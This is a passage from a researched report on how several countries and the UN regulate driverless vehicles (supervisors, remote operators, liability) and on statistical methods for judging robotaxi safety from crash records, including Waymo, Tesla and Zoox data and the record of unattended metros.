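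Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles allows a "fully" automated car to operate without manual controls or a driver, but only on roads that the police designate. A "highly" automated car must have both. These terms correspond roughly to Levels 5 and 4, so on a literal reading, a Level 4 robotaxi limited to one city would still need a steering wheel and a driver. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN's draft rules and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

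### Placing the duty on a company

The UK has no equivalent of the technical supervisor. When ministers authorise an automated feature, they must specify whether it works with or without a user-in-charge, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Every authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. A car that travels without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. One company may hold both roles.

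The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. It will need staff to do this, but the law holds the company responsible rather than a particular employee. Using a vehicle without either a driver or licensed oversight is an offence under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The authorities can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and prosecutors can charge it with concealing safety information.

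In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and allow trial driverless taxi services from spring 2026. Detailed licensing rules will determine whether "oversight" requires a well-staffed control room or little more than a phone number.

The European Union approves the vehicle and leaves its member states to regulate how it operates. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes a remote operator optional. If the manufacturer's safety plan includes one, passengers must be able to call the operator by audio and video, and the operator must be able to open powered doors. The operator may never drive, but can ask the car, once it has stopped, to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

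The EU rules do not require a steering wheel. A car that someone can drive manually at more than 6 km/h counts as a "dual-mode" vehicle and has a driver's seat. It may switch between manual and automated driving only while stationary, so even a capable driver in the seat cannot take over while it is moving. Below 6 km/h, an employee may move a car by remote control while standing within 10 metres and keeping it in view.

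Passengers must be able to request a stop and to get out once the car is stationary. The rule on restarting is weaker, because a car may leave its minimal risk condition without human involvement once its self-checks confirm that the cause has gone. After a crash, the car must aim to stop and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the rules don't explicitly require it to check first whether someone is underneath. The Cruise robotaxi was attempting such a manoeuvre when it dragged a pedestrian.

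The EU's small-series scheme lets manufacturers register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis, and is lower than the 2,500 vehicles a year that the United States allows each manufacturer with an exemption.

### What the UN regulation adds

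On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years. The second text, due to become UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles and recognize each other's approvals.

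Regulation No. 185 cannot apply before the end of January 2027. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

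The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to clarify how they apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. For example, the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed changing the steering regulation so that authorities could approve vehicles without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA is making similar changes to the American standards one at a time.

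The UN rules recognize automated features that rely on a "fallback user" and features that do not, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed wording to clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operational design domain.

The largest gap is remote assistance, which the working group listed among the topics that the first versions do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car could therefore win approval even if it depended on remote staff to keep traffic moving, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Each country will have to decide how many staff an operator needs and how fast they must answer. A UK proposal for the guidance on police instructions would let manufacturers comply by using remote staff or by allowing the officer to drive. A car with no wheel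 would have to rely on remote staff, which the first versions do not cover.

Approval under the UN rules will depend mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of how it manages safety, and monitoring in service, with less weight on pass-or-fail tests. The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. That caution is reasonable because the result depends heavily on how well each authority can question a manufacturer's safety case.

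### Should the law require a human fallback?

Supporters of a human fallback want someone present who can act when the software cannot. The Teamsters, an American union that represents many truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a trained operator aboard heavy automated trucks. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. The union also has jobs to protect, but its safety argument is serious because a heavy truck stopped on a motorway is dangerous.

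Crash victims can receive compensation without a named human, although having one also seems to make responsibility clearer. Under German law, the vehicle's keeper remains liable. The parliament's researchers consider this a reliable protection for victims, though insurers and manufacturers may still dispute who bears the final cost. In the UK, insurers pay first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024).

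Criminal blame is harder to assign fairly. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although its oversight was poor. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A law that requires a nominal supervisor can put someone in that position without preventing any crashes.

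Respect for passengers' autonomy is a reason to require that they be able to end a trip and reach someone who can help. It is also a reason not to require a licensed driver aboard, because that would exclude many people who cannot drive. The National Federation of the Blind, an American advocacy group, has opposed such requirements for this reason.

The industry's main objection is cost. The German digital association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a full inspection every 90 days is disproportionate because the cars monitor themselves continuously, and that the pre-departure check does not need a physical test drive. But self-monitoring misses faults that the car cannot recognize, so regulators should want evidence from past inspections before they relax the interval. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University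 of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), makes a stronger case for common, technology-neutral rules, which save developers from meeting different requirements in each country.

The best legal requirement would specify what help passengers and other road users must receive, and how quickly. Requiring one supervisor for every three cars ensures that people are on duty, but they may still be inattentive or unable to move a stranded car. A company could meet a response-time rule with fewer staff and better software, as long as it proved that it could respond in time even under the worst conditions.

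### One stopped robotaxi in three countries

Suppose a robotaxi without a steering wheel loses a sensor and stops in the middle lane of a busy city road with two passengers aboard. Some minutes later, a van hits it from behind. In the table, we assume that the service has all the approvals it needs and that the UK Act is fully in force.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must respond to the stop | The technical supervisor | The licensed operator | The operator's supervisor |
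| What they must do | Contact the passengers without delay; assess any manoeuvre the car proposes | Detect and respond to the problem, as the licence requires | Deal with the stopped car; after the collision, alert emergency services and send someone |
| Who pays injured people first | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer, if the robotaxi caused the crash | The insurer of the party operating the car |
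| Who may face penalties | The supervisor or keeper, for neglecting a duty | The self-driving entity or operator | The operator or supervisor, for neglecting a duty |

The van driver may share the blame in all three countries, since drivers should be able to stop for a stationary car. The passengers would not be liable for the driving in any of them, because they had no way to control the car.

Whether the car can leave the lane depends more on its design than on who is responsible. If it has EU approval and can still drive, the German supervisor could instruct it to move to a lay-by 50 metres away at 6 km/h, which would take 30 seconds. If the lost sensor makes that unsafe, somebody has to come and move the car, and none of the three laws can ensure that a recovery crew arrives before the van does.

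Germany's duty to contact passengers without delay is easy to meet for one car. If a software fault stopped 100 cars at once, as in Wuhan, and ten supervisors spent three minutes on each call, the last passengers would wait about 27 minutes for a call. An authority that approves an operating area should therefore ask how the company would staff its response to such a fault.

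## Judging safety from the operating record

Once a driverless service is running, an authority can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but a careless comparison can be badly wrong. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives a figure of 42,017 miles per accident for automated test cars between 2014 and 2017, against about 500,000 for conventional cars. But California required the testing companies to report any damage, however small, while ordinary drivers report only some of their crashes to the police.

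### Making the comparison fair

An assessor can remove much of the distortion by matching the two sets of data:

- Take human crashes from the same kinds of street in the same places. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years that most studies cover, so researchers leave out human drivers' freeway crashes and freeway miles.
- Count only crashes that would appear in both sets of records, and keep serious ones separate from scrapes. A fleet could have fewer scrapes than human drivers and still kill more people.
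- Correct for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that the police do not hear of 32% of injury crashes. The assessor therefore divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.
- Count vehicles on both sides. When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a company's records count its own vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, according to Waymo.
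- Record which software was driving, because a new release can be better or worse than the one that produced the record.

Early reports on Tesla's robotaxis show how much these corrections matter. TechSpot counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000. It compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after a correction for under-reporting. By those figures, Tesla's cars crashed about nine or four times as often as people did. But the human figures appear to count each crash once, however many vehicles it involved. If each vehicle is counted instead, the corrected human rate is about one every 115,000 miles, and Tesla's cars crashed about twice as often. Nine crashes are also few enough that Tesla's true rate could be close to the human one. The reports can't be dismissed as minor scrapes, though, because in June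 2025, the month the service began, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold to near the level that police use.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate crash rates. The best independent study is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

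Waymo's own researchers have studied more miles. Their latest peer-reviewed paper, from 2025, compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and finds that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table's intervals for Waymo's figures are based on its crash counts and assume that the human rate is exact.

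| Source | Kind of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | With an injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With an injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–86% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

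The last row is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has a police report confirming the severity. Three more confirmed cases would reduce the difference to 90%.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with vehicles there, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. For rear-end crashes the figures were 88 and 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. A car has less control over being hit from behind, which happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often. The interval for that figure runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the difference could be due to chance.

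Small samples can also mislead. The IIHS study found that the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes. Waymo's larger record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower, so the age of the other cars does not fully explain Waymo's advantage. But liability claims mainly reflect crashes for which someone blames the insured vehicle,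 so they are a narrower measure than injuries from all crashes.

All these figures combine years of driving by different software versions. Waymo's first 71.1 million miles included 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200 million miles included about 45, or 0.22 per million. Better software may explain the drop, but Waymo's expansion into new cities and changes in how it classifies crashes may also have contributed. An assessor should ask for the rate since the last major software release, even though its confidence interval will be wider because it covers fewer miles.

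### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. Its employees wrote the peer-reviewed papers, and even the IIHS study relies on the company's mileage and crash descriptions. Anyone can repeat the calculations from the data Waymo publishes, but an outsider cannot easily check the mileage.

The descriptions may also favour the companies that write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from the same federal reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the text, though human readers may do better. When Jang used the damage records instead, automated vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers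 strike and are struck equally often in such crashes. The finding that automated vehicles seldom hit the vehicle in front therefore does not depend on the companies' wording.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. The bias is real, since no one was aboard in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often automated and human-driven crashes cause injury. According to The Verge Today, Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the better answer because it shows a similar reduction and doesn't depend on how many people were aboard.

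The group also objects that Waymo had driven only about 0.004% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. This matters little for common crashes, because a sample's precision depends on how many crashes it contains, not on its share of national mileage. The objection is stronger for deaths, which are so rare that Waymo's mileage is too small to support a firm conclusion about them.

Estimates of Waymo's safety depend heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, weighted towards the busy areas where its cars drive and corrected for under-reporting. The IIHS study uses 1.27, from police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and still 47% below the IIHS figure. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo, which reports every alleged injury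 and drives mostly in dense districts.

The human rates also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but it does not show that robotaxis drive as well as an alert, sober person. The record covers surface streets, so it cannot show whether Waymo's taxis were safe on the freeways from which California barred them in November.

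### Zoox, the Cybercab and runs with someone at the wheel

The safety record of a vehicle with a safety operator reflects the performance of both the automation and the person. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that Waymo's test cars had 14 crashes in about 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, and that the company's simulations predicted seven more if the drivers had been unable to take over. By that estimate, the drivers prevented a third of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. Later mileage was also mostly supervised. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles between 2019 and September 2020.

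Zoox's published crashes are weak evidence about its robotaxi without controls, because none of the 53 that the company filed appears in the federal data as a driverless run. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that ten of the 53, up to 2024, were likely police-reportable. Later events reveal particular faults but not how often they occur. For example, Zoox issued a software recall for 270 robotaxis after a 2025 collision in Las Vegas (Engadget, *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision*, 2025).

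Zoox considers 3 million miles of robotaxi driving enough for high confidence. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes over that distance, including four or five with injuries, and almost certainly no deaths. A record of that length could show that the robotaxis drive much worse than humans, but not that they cause fewer deaths. The monthly reports that NHTSA requires from Zoox would be more useful to outsiders if they were published with mileage.

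The Cybercab has an even shorter record. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight crashes after about two months of service, but this combines two kinds of driving. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* places four of them in the Austin robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In two of these, another vehicle hit a stopped Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab with a safety monitor aboard drove into a flooded pothole, and in the fourth, one carrying a passenger crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb. The last two look like minor driving errors.

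The other four crashes involved test drivers in prototypes with steering wheels, using what Tesla classed as driver assistance. Two caused injuries, and one happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* notes that Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four, so the public cannot tell who was at fault. An assessor should not add these crashes to the driverless record, but should still ask about them, because the same faults may exist in the driverless cars.

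Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. That gives 95% confidence that the injury-crash rate is below about 0.96 per million miles, less than the 1.42 that IIHS found for human drivers in Austin. But the total comes from Tesla and leaves out runs with safety monitors. It also includes other Tesla models, and the company limited its service to low-speed streets.

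No comparable mileage exists for the Cybercab alone. If 50 of them had each driven 100 miles a day for 45 days, they would have covered 225,000 miles. Even if they had injured no one, their true rate could still be 13 injury crashes per million miles, about nine times the human rate.

### How many miles it takes to show few deaths

Americans have had between about 1.1 and 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, and crashes happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is

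e^(−*r* × *n*)

This falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3, which gives the same 95% upper bound as for aircraft, 3/*n*.

To show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive

3 ÷ (1.2/100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a fatal crash. One fatal crash does not prove that the fleet is worse than human drivers, but it raises the distance needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
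|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough only if there had been no fatal crashes, and there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody could reasonably blame the Waymo, but the figures for human drivers also include vehicles that other drivers hit, so leaving this crash out would bias the comparison.

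The 1.2 figure is a rough benchmark because it counts deaths on all roads, including freeways. The IIHS study provides a closer match because it covers comparable streets, where 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash, Waymo's upper bound would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the IIHS rate but above 1.2. With two, it would be 2.3, which is above both.

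The absence of deaths in the IIHS study's 50 million Waymo miles was weak evidence that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

The formula ignores the cause of a fatal crash. If investigators trace the crash to a fault in software that every car runs, another car could crash the same way the next day. The operator may have to stop the fleet even if its average safety record is still better than that of human drivers. After a repair, the miles driven before it are weaker evidence of the fleet's safety. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need 15 months to collect 250 million on one version of its software. Regulators therefore have to rely on more common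 outcomes, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments, and assume that deaths will fall along with them.

### What unattended metros add

Metros have the longest record of carrying passengers without a driver aboard. Lille opened an unattended line in 1983, and by 2018 the public transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities.

Some accidents on driverless trains resulted from failures that nobody aboard could correct. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train left a terminus in the wrong direction because a broken wire had kept the command to reverse from reaching its motors. The control system did not detect the fault, and more than a dozen people were hurt. An attentive driver might have braked in either case.

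But manual driving caused a worse collision in Kuala Lumpur in 2021. An employee driving an empty train on a normally driverless line went the wrong way and hit a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200. Keeping controls for staff can therefore create a serious hazard if using them bypasses the automatic protection.

Three accidents are too few to establish a rate. Comparing automated and staffed lines would also need care, because automated lines tend to be newer and many have platform-edge doors that keep people off the track. An assessor who compared only deaths could credit the automation with lives that the doors saved.

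Evacuations are the most useful part of the record. During two long breakdowns in Vancouver in July 2014, passengers forced open the doors of stalled trains and walked along the elevated track. Staff then had to keep the power off until everyone was clear, which delayed the restart. A train with no employee aboard needs clear announcements and enough staff nearby to reach it before passengers lose patience. The stranding of passengers in Wuhan showed that robotaxi operators need the same.

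A metro's record provides much less evidence about driving. A train cannot steer, signals keep other trains away, and fences or tunnels exclude most of the people and objects that a car must recognize. A train can also stop on its track without being hit from behind, provided the signals work. Decades of safe metro service show that passengers can travel safely without a driver where engineers control the surroundings, but not that a robotaxi will notice a cyclist.

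### The same car with and without controls

To measure how removing the controls affects safety, researchers would have to compare the same automation with and without them. Comparing Waymo with Zoox would not isolate that effect, because their software, cars and streets also differ.

Waymo's cars run with the driver's seat empty, so their low crash rate is evidence that a fleet can operate safely on city streets without a driver aboard to take over. Removing the steering wheel would probably change that rate very little, but it would affect how often passengers interfere, how well the cabin protects them and how quickly staff can clear a stranded car. The crash studies don't measure any of these effects.

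The value of a capable person at the controls is harder to measure. A company could randomly assign cars to run with or without a safety operator, using the same software on the same streets at the same hours. But suppose the driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's do, and a safety operator would prevent a third of them. By a standard sample-size formula, each group would have to drive about 175 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of 15 mph, the supervised group would need almost 12 million hours of paid supervision.

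Studying each intervention would be cheaper. The company would record every time a safety operator took over during a supervised run and use a simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It would also have to record takeovers that caused or nearly caused a crash, which a company eager to prove the value of its safety operators might overlook. Independent researchers should check the simulations against later driverless runs, because a simulator that uses the company's assumptions may repeat the mistakes of the company's software.

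A trial of passenger controls could use two otherwise identical cars, one with a protected brake and one with only a stop-request button. The operator would log every press of either control, the reason for it, what the car had detected and whether stopping helped. These records would replace the invented numbers in the break-even calculation for a passenger brake. The trial should also record how long each stranded car blocks the road and whether staff could have moved it sooner if it had a steering wheel.

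The federal crash data cannot yet support such comparisons. Waymo lists no operator for a driverless car, while Cruise listed a remote one. Jang found that selecting only crashes with no operator therefore returned almost entirely Waymo crashes. The data also do not separate remote driving from remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA record who or what was driving just before each impact, and require every company to report supervised and driverless mileage separately, by month and place. To compare cars with and without controls, NHTSA would also need to record the software version and which controls a person aboard could have used.
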